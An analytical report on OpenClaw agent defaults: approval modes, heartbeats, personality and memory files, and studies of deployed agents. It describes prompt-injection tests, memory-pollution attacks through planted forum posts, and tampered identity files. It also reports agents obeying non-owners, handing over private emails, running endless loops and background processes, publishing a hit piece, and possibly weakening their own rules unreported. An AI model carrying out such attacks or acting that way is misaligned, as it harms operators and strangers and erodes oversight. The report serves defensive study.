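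OpenClaw has a similar opt-in mode called "auto", described in its post *Safer Than YOLO*. The mode runs any command that matches the operator's list. For any other command, it gives a reviewing model a short description that includes the command, its folder and the machine it would run on. The reviewer can let a low-risk command through once, and sends uncertain cases to the operator. In that post, which dates from May or earlier, the maintainers wrote, "We are not changing the default today", but said they would consider it if the mode proved useful. The current documentation gives the reviewer more latitude, including the power to refuse a command and give the agent a reason, but the default is still "full".

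Cost may be one obstacle. Anthropic stopped charging its subscribers for the classifier's extra computation when it changed the default. The OpenClaw Foundation supplies no models, so operators would have to pay for each review or use some of their subscription on it, and someone running a small model at home might have no good reviewer. But the maintainers do not give cost as a reason, and operators could limit it by having the reviewer check only commands not on the list.

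The risk of running without checks also depends heavily on the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With permission checks off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models at the time and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These results come from one set of attacks, in a test that one of the competitors paid for, and both companies have released newer models since. OpenClaw has the same permissive default for all the many models it works with, including small ones, which are more susceptible to this kind of manipulation according to its security page.

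People rejected plans thirteen times as often as individual commands, perhaps because plans come up less often and are easier to judge. This suggests that approval prompts might be more worth reading if they were rarer and clearer. A hobbyist who cannot assess a line of shell code can still tell whether an email should go to three strangers. OpenClaw's approval cards can already show details of messages, payments and public posts, such as the number of recipients and whether they are outside the operator's organisation, but only when the tool requesting approval supplies them. These details don't affect whether OpenClaw asks for approval.

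### Other answers to the same question

In the first half of 2026, Hermes Agent asked the operator for approval only when a command matched a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. This produces far fewer prompts than asking about every command, but a harmful command that isn't on the list runs without approval. OpenClaw's maintainers note that a rule that recognises a delete command may miss the same command wrapped inside another program, so OpenClaw now looks inside the common kinds of wrapper.

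Hermes can also run commands, access files and execute Python code in a separate environment while the main program stays where it is. How much this protects the operator depends on which accounts and files the environment can reach.

In Paperclip, the operator acts as the board of a company staffed by agents and can approve higher-level decisions, such as a new hire or the chief executive agent's strategy. The program that runs each agent, such as Claude Code or OpenClaw, mainly determines what that agent may do on the machine. An operator could therefore review every hire carefully and still have agents that run shell commands without asking.

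NVIDIA's NemoClaw comes closest to denying by default. It runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox called OpenShell, which blocks connections to any internet address not on an approved list and prompts the operator about new ones. These prompts are less frequent than prompts about commands, and they appear when data would leave the machine. But NemoClaw cannot distinguish a good message from a bad one when both go to an approved service, so an agent with permission to use the parent's email account could still write to the wrong person.

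### Waking without a message

OpenClaw starts each heartbeat turn by adding a standard message to the agent's main conversation. In the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the message told the agent to read a checklist file called HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly, not to revive old tasks from earlier chats, and to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. OpenClaw discards that reply, so the operator sees nothing.

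The default interval is 30 minutes, which makes 48 turns a day, or 1,440 in a 30-day month, unless the operator sets quiet hours. The actual number is often lower. In May, the interval was an hour for operators who connected through an Anthropic login rather than an ordinary API key, which halved the total. OpenClaw also skipped the turn if HEARTBEAT.md existed but contained only headings and blank lines. If the file was missing, the turn went ahead and the model decided what to do, so deleting the checklist would not have stopped the heartbeats.

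These turns can be expensive. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat that includes the full conversation history uses around 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that model providers charge for. At 48 turns a day, that comes to 4.8 million tokens, even if the operator asks for nothing. Starting each heartbeat in a fresh conversation reduces a turn to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, but that option is off by default.

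The standard message tells the agent to stick to a checklist and otherwise stay quiet, but the template for the operating rules conflicts with this. It tells the agent to use the turn productively and not to answer every heartbeat with HEARTBEAT_OK, the reply for when there is nothing to do, which implies that staying quiet too often is a failure. The model receives both texts, and how the agent resolves the conflict will depend on the model and on what else is in its workspace. A careful model might use the time to tidy its notes, while one more inclined to act might look for something to do. The template also has rules about emails and public posts, but they limit the agent only if the model follows them.

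### Where the messages go

A separate default determines who receives what the agent writes at the end of a scheduled turn. OpenClaw has changed it repeatedly.

| Version or date | Default destination |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | The last contact or channel the agent had used |
| 2026.2.24 (February) | Nobody. Direct messages blocked even if the operator chose a destination |
| 2026.2.25 (February) | Nobody. Direct messages allowed again if the operator chose a destination |
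| May 2026 documentation | Nobody |
| November 2026 documentation | The operator's own direct messages |

The January setting was convenient when the agent talked only to its operator. If the last conversation had been in a group or with somebody else, an unprompted message could end up there. In the release notes for version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) gave leaks and spam into Discord and other direct messages as the reason for the change. OpenClaw (2026) removed the block on direct messages in the next release, which suggests that the block had also stopped people from receiving alerts they had set up.

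When the default destination was "nobody", the heartbeat still ran and cost money, but a hobbyist who kept that default might never learn what the agent had done. The February change mostly made the agent quieter, while the current arrangement, described in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, makes its activity visible to the operator. Setup now creates one scheduled job called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider suggests another interval, waits until the agent is idle and reports to the operator privately. The operator can edit or delete the job in the same list as other automations, and OpenClaw does not restore a deleted job after an update.

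These settings apply only to the agent's final reply, not to what it does during the turn, so an agent whose reply goes to nobody can still email a stranger. A scheduled turn can also use the messaging tool, and the February release notes include a fix for duplicate messages sent that way.

Approval prompts work poorly for scheduled jobs. If an operator turns them on and a scheduled job needs approval, OpenClaw shows the request only in its browser page and apps, not in chat. If none of these is connected, it refuses the command immediately, so an operator who tightens the command settings may find that jobs failed overnight. OpenClaw partly solves this by letting the operator approve one exact command for one job, which later runs can repeat without asking. If the command changes by even one character, the approval no longer applies. This works for a nightly backup that always runs the same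 command, but not for open-ended instructions to find what needs doing.

### What agents did with the freedom

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, is the most detailed public account of OpenClaw agents that could act without approval and without being asked. In the February 2026 trial, the agents had their own email accounts, a shared Discord server, lasting memory and a shell. Some researchers made ordinary requests and others tried to cause trouble. The paper describes eleven failures, chosen to show what can happen, so it does not give a failure rate.

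In one group of cases, the agents obeyed people who did not own them. Researchers with no authority over an agent asked it to run commands, transfer files and hand over private emails, and it usually complied if the request was not obviously harmful. The agents had no reliable way to tell whose interests should come first when several people talked to them.

OpenClaw isn't meant to be used this way. Its security page says the program is unsuitable for a group of people who don't trust one another, and warns that everyone who can message an agent effectively shares its permissions. By default, most of the twenty researchers would have received a pairing code instead of a reply if they had sent an agent a direct message. But hobbyists do add their agents to group chats, where the result depends on whom the operator lets in and whether the model can keep track of who is who.

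The looping case bears more directly on initiative. A researcher who owned neither agent asked two agents to pass messages to each other, and they did so for at least nine days. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, less than OpenClaw's own estimate for a single heartbeat with full history, so the cost was trivial. The duration is more of a concern. Neither agent treated the conversation as complete, and neither owner stopped it. In other instances, agents answered a simple request by starting a background process with no end point, which would keep running after everyone had forgotten about it.

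The agents did much less when left to themselves. They had heartbeats, scheduled jobs and permission to act, but they rarely used them to start anything. The clearest example is the agent that kept asking for instructions, though faulty scheduling in early versions makes the finding hard to interpret.

Shapira and colleagues loosened several settings, including shell access, and let many people interact with the agents, so the trial is not a test of OpenClaw's defaults alone. Loosening shell access changed less than it sounds, because the February version of OpenClaw already ran commands on the host without approval. Their set-up was also safer than a typical hobbyist's in one way, because the agents ran on rented machines without personal files.

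Nearly all the problems in the trial began with a person's request. If that is typical, tighter limits on who can instruct an agent and what it can run would prevent more harm than a less frequent heartbeat. This may be less true of newer models. Anthropic now promotes Claude Opus 5 as practical to leave working for hours, and a model trained to persist at long tasks might also do more when a timed turn tells it to be productive. A fairly simple experiment could settle this by running identical agents with the "Proactive check" on and off and counting the outbound actions that nobody requested. The thirteen-agent experiment with different workspace files does not test this, because all its agents had the same heartbeat instructions.

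## Default personality files and how far they steer an agent

OpenClaw's default personality file, SOUL.md, was just over 200 words long in late November 2026. Most of it concerns tone, but a few lines affect what the agent does. The maintainers made some of the wording bolder during the year.

### The default text

The first "core truth" in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* is to be "genuinely helpful, not performatively helpful", which means the model should skip openers such as "Great question!" and just answer. This is the easiest line to follow and to check because it names specific phrases to avoid.

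"Have opinions" is a broader instruction, under which the model should disagree, prefer some things to others, and find things amusing or boring. It discourages the balanced list of considerations that chatbots often give when asked for advice. If the parent with the school emails asks which of two after-school clubs looks better, the agent should pick one. A good argument for the line is that language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them, and an agent that points out a mistake is more useful than one that praises it. But the line doesn't distinguish opinions about a plan from opinions about a person, or a private chat from a public forum.

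The April 2026 version included the line "You're allowed to disagree". By July, this permission had become an instruction, "Disagree", in an earlier copy of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*.

"Be resourceful before asking" is the line most likely to change an agent's actions. It instructs the model to read the file, check the context and search before asking the operator. In April the instruction ended with "Then ask if you're stuck." By July the maintainers had replaced that sentence with "Come back with answers, not questions", which is still there.

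Suppose the parent tells the agent to clear out the old school emails, and the model can't tell whether "old" means last month or last year. The April text explicitly allows it to ask. The current text gives it a reason to guess, and with OpenClaw's default command settings, no approval prompt appears before the deletion. The model also has to reconcile this with default text that favors caution, including a reminder that it is a guest in someone's life and, in the April operating rules, an instruction not to run destructive commands without asking. An operator who installed OpenClaw in April and never edited the file may still have the older sentence, since updates don't overwrite the file.

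The file ends its description of tone with "Not a corporate drone. Not a sycophant. Just... good." These lines leave a lot to the model's interpretation. Corporate writing includes jargon and stock politeness, but also disclaimers, careful wording and polite refusals. A model that associates caution with corporate language might drop some of the caution along with the language, though this is conjecture. The remaining lines cover the agent's identity and memory, private information and outbound actions.

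### The Molty prompt

Near the top of the template, a link offers "a sharper version" and leads to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*. The guide recommends short, specific rules and gives "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad one. It also contains the Molty prompt, a text that the operator pastes into a chat with the agent. The agent then rewrites its own SOUL.md according to eight instructions:

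1. Have strong opinions and stop hedging with "it depends".
2. Delete every rule that sounds corporate or could appear in an employee handbook.
3. Add a rule against stock openers.
4. Answer in one sentence if one is enough.
5. Use humour, but don't force it.
6. Speak up when the operator is about to do something dumb.
7. Swear when it suits the moment.
8. Add a line about being an assistant the operator would want to talk to at 2am.

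The prompt was circulating by 11 February 2026, less than two weeks after the project took the name OpenClaw. That day 蚁工厂 (2026), a technology blogger on the Chinese social network Weibo, posted all eight instructions with a translation and credited them to Peter Steinberger. Another copy appeared three days later in *OpenClaw的班味儿太重?* (roughly, "Is OpenClaw too much like the office?", 2026), a post on the forum Indie Hackers. The official documentation included the prompt by May and still did in late November.

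The second instruction is the riskiest. It is meant to remove dull language, but the protective lines in the default file are the ones that would fit best in an employee handbook. Most employers would print "Don't leak private things into shared or public spaces", and they would also want staff to check before sending something nobody had asked for. A model that applies the handbook test literally would delete these rules and keep the one about finding things boring. The April version of the privacy rule, "Private things stay private. Period.", might have been more likely to survive because it sounds less like a policy.

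How much protection an operator loses depends on the model and on the rest of the workspace. A careful model may keep a privacy rule however it is worded. The prompt changes only SOUL.md, and in April the default operating rules separately limited public posts, the use of private data and destructive commands. OpenClaw also warns operators that "Personality is not permission to be sloppy" and advises them to keep operating rules in AGENTS.md. A model may even refuse to make the change, as the Indie Hackers post says a friend's agent did when asked to replace its "soul".

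But the Molty prompt has no step where the agent shows the operator what it deleted. Under the default file, the agent is supposed to tell the user if it changes SOUL.md, but an operator who just requested the change already knows about it. To find out whether a privacy rule is gone, the operator has to open the file, and someone who pastes in a ready-made prompt may not do that.

The Molty prompt is a recipe rather than a default, but it makes the retention rate harder to interpret. A survey that compared workspaces with the shipped template would count operators who used the prompt as having customised their agents, even though the prompt and the template came from the same project. Several of the prompt's sentences also appear almost word for word in the personality file of MJ Rathbun, an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece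 on Me* reproduces the file.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, by Sarah Wilson and four colleagues at Columbia University, directly tests how much difference a personality file makes. In spring 2026 they ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post and comment in topic communities.

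A scheduled job started a session for each agent about every twenty minutes, for a total of around 400 sessions per agent. All thirteen had the same heartbeat checklist. In every session they were supposed to answer replies, read the 25 newest posts, comment on three of them, upvote what they liked, and write a post of their own if they had something to say. Moltbook required them to solve a disguised arithmetic problem before each contribution became visible.

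The control agent used OpenClaw's default files, apart from the checklist, and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of the other twelve differed from it in one main respect:

- Four had a new personality file. Oracle was cryptic and spoke rarely, Explainer unpacked everything, Contrarian challenged any consensus, and Mirror adapted to whoever it was talking to.
- Four had the default files but a different model.
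- Four had extra operating rules. Two had full freedom to post and two had instructions to be cautious. One agent in each pair kept a memory between sessions, and the other had none.

Wilson and colleagues then collected the agents' posts and comments and counted features of the text. The question figure is the number of question marks as a percentage of the number of sentences. The contradiction figure is the same percentage for phrases on a list that includes "I disagree", "However", "Actually" and "But".

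| Agent | What differed | Words per post or comment | Questions | Contradictions | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 92 | 7.8% | 10.8% | 8 |
| Oracle | Personality | 9 | 0% | 3.2% | 5 |
| Explainer | Personality | 261 | 6.2% | 10.6% | 9 |
| Contrarian | Personality | 122 | 23.4% | 32.7% | 7 |
| Mirror | Personality | 84 | 4.8% | 7.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 2.1% | 16.3% | 5 |
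| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 191 | 1.6% | 20.2% | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 0% | 15.4% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144 | 2.6% | 13.6% | 6 |
| Maverick | Rules: free, with memory | 89 | 18.6% | 6.3% | 8 |
| Drifter | Rules: free, no memory | 66 | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5 |
| Sentinel | Rules: cautious, with memory | 85 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4 |
| Ghost | Rules: cautious, no memory | 93 | 5.3% | 7.0% | 11 |

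The personality files produced the largest differences in style. Explainer wrote 28 times as many words per contribution as Oracle, and Contrarian used contradiction phrases three times as often as the control. Changing the model also had a large effect on length, though less than the personality files did. The four agents with extra rules stayed fairly close to the control.

Contrarian also hedged the most. Phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" made up 0.92% of its words, compared with 0.26% for the control. The first instruction of the Molty prompt treats strong opinions and less hedging as one change, but in this agent more disagreement came with more hedging. (Its file called for intellectual confidence but didn't mention hedging.)

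### Weaknesses of the experiment

In their abstract, Wilson and colleagues call the personality file "the dominant behavioral lever". They later write that no layer of configuration dominates everywhere, which fits their data better. The 28-fold range in average length depends on Oracle, whose file states that one precise sentence is better than a paragraph. Without Oracle, the longest average among the personality agents is 3.1 times the shortest. Among the four agents with substitute models, the ratio is 2.3.

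Each condition had only one agent, and the paper reports no significance tests. A second agent with identical files might have behaved differently. Four hundred sessions don't make up for having one agent per condition, because an agent's sessions are not independent. OpenClaw kept one continuing conversation per agent, so an argument that Contrarian got into on Monday could still influence its comments on Thursday.

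The nine agents that kept the default SOUL.md show roughly how much agents vary for other reasons. Their averages ranged from 66 to 216 words for length, from 0% to 18.6% for questions, and from 4.8% to 20.2% for contradictions. Contrarian falls outside the ranges for questions and contradictions, and Oracle and Explainer fall outside the range for length, so these three files very probably had a real effect. Mirror falls within all three ranges and stands apart from the nine only in its low rate of hedging. This is a demanding comparison because some of the nine had different models or rules, but it suggests that a less extreme personality file can be hard to detect in an agent's public writing.

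The message that woke the agents also differed between groups. The control and personality agents got instructions to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", the agents with extra rules "per your AGENTS.md operational rules", and the agents on other models "with the platform". The personality agents therefore got a reminder of their personality around 400 times. OpenClaw's standard heartbeat message has no such reminder, so the same files may have less influence in ordinary use.

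The difference in wake-up messages could also explain why all four agents with extra operating rules contradicted others less than the control did, even the two instructed to express opinions and take positions. The control's message kept directing it to a personality file with an instruction to have opinions, while the other four agents' messages directed them to their rules. This explanation is simpler than Wilson and colleagues' suggestion that the default operating rules make an agent more assertive than the modified ones. The modified files contained the whole default text, with new rules added at the end.

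The model is a better explanation for topic breadth than OpenClaw's default files, though the wake-up message or chance could also have contributed. The control took part in eight communities, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to the default files rather than to the model. But the four agents on other models had the same files and took part in one, one, five and six communities. If the files were responsible, those agents should have ranged about as widely as the control. The nine agents on Gemini averaged 6.8 communities, while the other four averaged 3.3.

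OpenClaw itself may have given the models different instructions. A May release note (OpenClaw, 2026) mentions personality guidance for GPT-5 in the default system prompt. If the April version used in the experiment already had this guidance, the GPT agent received personality instructions that the others did not.

Wilson and colleagues also attribute the narrow range of Oracle and Mirror partly to introversion. That explanation fits Oracle, but Mirror's file called for high volume and high responsiveness. The researchers rate Mirror as highly extroverted on one personality scale and introverted on another.

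The measures capture style, so "But I love this idea" would count as a contradiction and "This is nonsense" would not. The paper doesn't rate whether comments were hostile or false, or whether they revealed anything private. It also doesn't report how many posts and comments each agent made, although the researchers collected those totals. Those totals would have been the most useful figures for an operator who wants to know whether a personality file makes an agent more active. They would also help to interpret the community counts, since an agent that comments more often has more chances to reach a new community.

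The four personalities are also a poor guide to the choices hobbyists face. The researchers designed them to be as different as possible, and some of the files directly dictated the results. For example, Oracle asked no questions, but its file forbade them. (GPT 5.4 also asked none, with the default personality file and no such rule.) The new files replaced the whole default text, including its boundaries, so the experiment can't show which lines mattered. None of the thirteen agents had a blank SOUL.md or one rewritten with the Molty prompt. The experiment shows that replacing the default can change an agent's style a great deal, but it doesn't measure how the default compares with having no personality file.

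### From tone to action

For the people an agent deals with, a personality file's effect on the agent's actions matters more than its effect on how the agent sounds. Some research on personality prompts measures neither. According to Wilson and colleagues, Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) found that such prompts reliably shift a model's scores on personality questionnaires. A model that describes itself as agreeable on a questionnaire may still make mistakes such as deleting the wrong files.

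A few results in the Columbia data suggest that general instructions about character or caution can have little effect on what an agent does. Ghost's rules told it to think carefully before joining new communities and not to engage when uncertain, but it appeared in eleven communities, more than any other agent. The rules also called for short responses, but Ghost's were slightly longer than the control's. Sentinel, which had the same cautious rules plus a memory, appeared in four communities. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost couldn't form a habit of returning to the same places because it had no memory. That is possible, but there was only one agent of each kind, so the difference could also be due to chance.

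The shared checklist may have had more influence on what the agents did than any personality file. It said to complete every step in every session, including commenting on three posts, whereas Oracle's file called for one post or comment per long session. Nine agents had a default personality file that said to ask before acting externally when in doubt, but they still commented publicly all week without a person approving each comment. The model may not have treated these instructions as conflicting, since the checklist required the comments. A hobbyist's agent could behave the same way, and a line about being careful will probably do little if the operator has also scheduled a job that tells the agent to post.

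In at least one prominent case, a company blamed tone instructions for serious misconduct. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Willison (2025) reports that xAI, in a post-mortem posted from Grok's account, blamed a set of prompt instructions, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Much like "have opinions" or "not a corporate drone", that line is about manner and contains no request for abuse. The evidence is limited, because the company was explaining its own failure and other parts of the system could have contributed. Before the post-mortem appeared, people had suspected an earlier change to Grok's prompt. Willison argued that even if that change had unlocked the behaviour, the fact that it could do so suggested xAI was less careful about model safety than other providers.

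If Willison is right, the same personality file could be harmless with one model and harmful with another, so a maintainer who tests a new line on a well-behaved model learns little about how a small local model will respond.

Testing how SOUL.md affects what agents do would need a different design from Columbia's. Researchers could give fresh agents a test inbox and an ambiguous request, such as clearing out old emails, and record whether each agent asked a question, deleted something it should have kept or contacted somebody unprompted. The agents would get the same wake-up message and differ only in their SOUL.md, which could be blank, the April default, the current default or a file rewritten with the Molty prompt. Comparing the two defaults would show whether "Come back with answers, not questions" leads to more wrong guesses.

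Such a test would need many more agents, because serious mistakes should be fairly rare. If 5% of agents deleted the wrong emails with one file and 10% with another, researchers would need about 435 runs per file to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing four files would take about 1,740 runs per model. That is feasible in a simulated inbox, where a run could last a few minutes and a wrong deletion would do no harm.

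## Default text that tells agents to remember and describe themselves

OpenClaw's default SOUL.md begins with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." According to the file, the agent wakes up fresh each session, the workspace files are its memory, and SOUL.md is "yours to evolve". An agent that acts on this text produces self-narration, which is first-person writing about itself in its memory files, its personality file or public posts. OpenClaw feeds much of that writing into later sessions, where the model reads it as information about who it is.

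### How a remark becomes a fact

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so whatever an agent seems to remember comes from its files. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examines OpenClaw's code as of June, reports that the model writes notes with ordinary file tools and that OpenClaw inserts MEMORY.md again when a new session starts.

Suppose the parent with the school emails laughs at a dry joke about the parking rules. The agent notes in MEMORY.md that it has a dry sense of humour and that the parent enjoys it. The next morning the agent reads the note, makes more dry jokes and records how the parent responds. A few weeks later it adds a line about sarcasm to SOUL.md, which makes the humour a standing instruction. The underlying model has not changed. The agent can't check whether the first note was accurate unless it goes back to the old transcript.

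An agent may also read notes that a different model wrote. OpenClaw has a tool that lets an agent switch its session to another model, which then reads the previous model's notes as its own.

### Who may change which file

Both the operator and the agent can edit any workspace file. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save important information just before it condenses a long conversation, so saving it doesn't depend on the agent's initiative. The table shows what the SOUL.md template and OpenClaw's AGENTS.md template allowed in November 2026.

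| File | What the agent may write there | Restriction in the template |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Changes to its own character | Tell the user |
| AGENTS.md | Lessons and working conventions | None |
| USER.md | The operator's preferences, phrased as commands | Current preferences only, within a 4,000-character budget |
| MEMORY.md | Significant events, decisions and lessons | Only in direct chats with the operator |
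| Daily notes | A raw log of what happened | None beyond a general rule to skip secrets |

Like the rest of the templates, these restrictions are only instructions to the model. The lack of one for AGENTS.md is the most worrying, because that file contains the operating rules, including the limits on destructive commands and unrequested public posts. Neither template asks the agent to report changes to those rules, so an agent that has concluded that its operator finds confirmations annoying could weaken one of the limits without mentioning it.

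The agent is supposed to record preferences in USER.md as undated directives that begin with words such as "Always" or "Never". If the parent says on a hectic morning not to bother with the school newsletters, the agent might write "Never mention school newsletters" and would then follow that rule in later sessions, even when a newsletter announces a closure. The daily notes may still show where the rule came from, but the agent would have to check them.

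### From "working directory" to "home"

OpenClaw's default text began to describe the workspace as part of a self in December 2025. On 20 December, the operating rules that Steinberger had written still began with "This folder is the assistant's working directory" and put the word "memory" in quotation marks. The next day's version opened with "This folder is home. Treat it that way." It called the script for the first conversation a birth certificate and told the agent to "figure out who you are". Steinberger gave the reason in his note on the change: "New agents should boot with spark, not corporate drone energy." Much of the practical content stayed the same, including which files the agent had to read before responding and the instruction to keep private data private.

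According to The Agent Smiths' blog post *your agent has a soul file its empty*, Steinberger asked Claude to write its own personality file instead of writing a system prompt for it. Claude's file included the line "I wrote this but I won't remember writing it", and Steinberger created a public repository for the idea on 2 December. If this account is right, the template's language about waking up fresh began as a model's output, and OpenClaw now supplies similar language to every new agent.

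The operating rules kept the December language until at least July 2026. The documentation still included the version that originated with Steinberger that month, but no longer did by November.

| Subject | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The folder | "This folder is home" | A place for "workspace conventions" |
| First-conversation script | "Your birth certificate" | A script to set up identity and workspace |
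| Continuity | "You wake up fresh each session" | "Use files for continuity across sessions" |
| MEMORY.md | "Like a human's long-term memory", with thoughts and opinions | Durable facts, events, decisions and lessons |
| The operator's preferences | No separate instructions | Commands in USER.md |

The new wording probably arrived with version 2026.9.3 in September. OpenClaw's *Release notes* list a change that simplified the AGENTS.md template "while preserving its rules" to give new workspaces more direct guidance. They don't mention selfhood, and the maintainers don't appear to have explained the change elsewhere. It looks more like tidying than a change of philosophy. The new file states that personality and tone belong in SOUL.md, and it omits the "home" and "birth certificate" wording, which the maintainers apparently did not count among the rules to preserve.

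SOUL.md has changed much less. OpenClaw's early 2026 version followed the reminder about access to someone's life with "That's intimacy", which the maintainers have since cut. The wording of the passage on continuity has not changed. OpenClaw's optional operating rules go further than the standard template by putting "Keep it current" under a heading that marks the soul file as required.

### Dreaming

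While the operating rules became plainer, OpenClaw turned on a feature that leads agents to write more about themselves. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a job that runs at 3am and selects recent notes for long-term memory. The job was still off by default in June but was on by default by November.

The job has three phases. The "light" phase collects and deduplicates recent material, the "REM" phase looks for recurring themes, and the "deep" phase scores each candidate and adds the best ones to MEMORY.md. More than half of the score depends on how relevant the candidate was in past searches and how often its subject has come up. OpenClaw also writes a short narrative about the night's material in a Dream Diary, which it keeps in a separate file, DREAMS.md.

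The maintainers have built several software-enforced protections into this process. The job ignores transcripts from heartbeats and other scheduled sessions. It removes any candidate that came from an untrusted source, keeps a copy of the old MEMORY.md, and by default rejects a rewrite that would lose more than a quarter of the earlier entries. The model decides what to add, merge or replace, but OpenClaw assembles the new file from the original notes. It does not use the diary as a source, which keeps the diary's colourful account of the agent's night from being recorded as fact.

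The filter leaves two gaps. It admits notes that originated with the agent, so a remark the agent keeps making about itself could still qualify. It also applies only to the nightly job. An agent can write to MEMORY.md directly at other times, and the operating rules tell it to review that file every few days.

### The memory pollution study

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something an agent reads in the background can enter its memory and change its later advice. The tests used the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw, which ran heartbeats in the same session as the operator's conversation.

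The researchers built a private copy of the agent forum Moltbook and planted false posts on it, covering nine scenarios. Some posts recommended software versions with known security holes, some promoted risky financial products, and some cited academic papers that did not exist. Five agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during heartbeats. Each had a different SOUL.md: Bold, Cheerful, Curious, Wise or Skeptical.

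In the first experiment, the operator asked a related question immediately afterwards in the same session. When the post came from a moderator and every comment agreed with it, Bold followed the false information in 61% of runs and Skeptical in 17%. Since these agents shared a model and configuration, this is better evidence than the Columbia experiment that a personality file can change an agent's decisions as well as its style. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the poster's status. Giving the agents web search made little difference.

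The second experiment tested long-term memory. The agents read the post, did unrelated tasks, and then received one of five levels of prompting to save, from none to an explicit request to update MEMORY.md. The researchers then asked the question in a new session. In the third experiment, they hid the false post among 19 harmless ones.

| Operator's request to save | Saved the false claim (single post) | Misled later (single post) | Saved the false claim (one post in 20) | Misled later (one post in 20) |
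|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint to jot things down | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request that names MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

These figures are for agents without web search. With web search, the highest rate of later misleading advice fell from 75.6% to 42.2% for the single post, and from 17.8% to 11.1% for the mixed feed.

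The last two columns are closer to ordinary use than the 91% figure featured in the abstract, but they rest on few cases. Five agents and nine scenarios make 45 runs per prompt, so 17.8% is eight runs. All of the results come from one model family and were scored by an AI judge.

In the first row, no agent saved a false claim unless the operator asked it to save something, even though OpenClaw's own template already told agents to capture what matters. That instruction was apparently not enough in a short session, but it could be enough over several weeks, when an agent has time to condense long conversations and review its notes. The nightly job in current versions also saves memories without any request, though its filters should exclude most of what Zhang and colleagues planted.

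Zhang and colleagues are most persuasive on how agents lose track of their sources. A claim that an agent finds on a forum comes with an author and comments, but the note the agent saves in MEMORY.md may include neither. In a later session, the claim looks like the agent's own knowledge. The same can happen to a statement about the agent's character.

People can also exploit this deliberately. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent, Their Asset* that altered identity files can redirect an agent's behaviour in later sessions. As a defence, they told agents to wait for the owner's approval before editing their memory and identity files. The success rate of malicious edits fell from 87% to 5%, but the rate for legitimate edits also fell, from 100% to 13% or less, depending on the model. Fewer legitimate edits may be lost in practice, because an owner could approve the ones that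 were waiting.

### Measuring drift

Hardly anyone has measured how self-edited files change over time. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It placed 25 agents in a simulated world with scarce water and gave each a fixed original profile and an editable copy. Once an agent had accumulated enough important memories, it compared the two and decided whether to revise the copy.

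Few agents revised their profiles. In runs of 40 time steps, five of the 25 did so when the threshold for reflection was low, two when it was higher and one when it was highest. Lower thresholds also led to earlier revisions. Each threshold was tested in only one run, and many agents died before they could reflect, so the figures can't be used to predict how often an OpenClaw agent will edit SOUL.md. But they suggest that agents with more chances to reflect will rewrite their own descriptions more often.

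In a separate set of nine longer runs, the agents added 111 moral rules to their profiles. The largest group, 27 rules, concerned self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." One agent revised its profile five times without completing a trade. Ng and colleagues warn against treating these lines as evidence of introspection, because the prompt included a question about whether the agents had changed, and the model's training may encourage this kind of talk. They also distinguish changes in self-description from changes in behaviour, and their measure does not capture changes in behaviour.

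An agent's behaviour can drift even without files like SOUL.md. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on long coding sessions and found shifts in persona across several model families, and condensing the conversation did not reliably reverse them. A hobbyist who notices that an agent sounds different after a month therefore can't assume that SOUL.md is responsible. The developers of a similar framework admit in *SemaClaw* (2026) that they cannot detect when repeated edits have turned, for example, a code reviewer into a general assistant. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) proposes asking the agent the same questions at intervals and comparing the answers, which a maintainer could automate fairly easily.

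### Selfhood language or memory?

No published experiment appears to separate the effect of telling an agent that it is "becoming someone" from the effect of giving it a memory. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) comes closest, with a small test that separates the effect of editing an agent's self-description from the effect of the memories the agent accumulates while using it.

Tallam gave an agent a description that called for careful reasoning, then replaced that description with one that called for quick, decisive answers. In one condition, the agent also built up memories under the new description. In another, Tallam restored the original description but left those memories in place. A second model scored the agent's answers to five work problems, such as whether to pay a suspicious invoice.

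| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| New description | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| New description and memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

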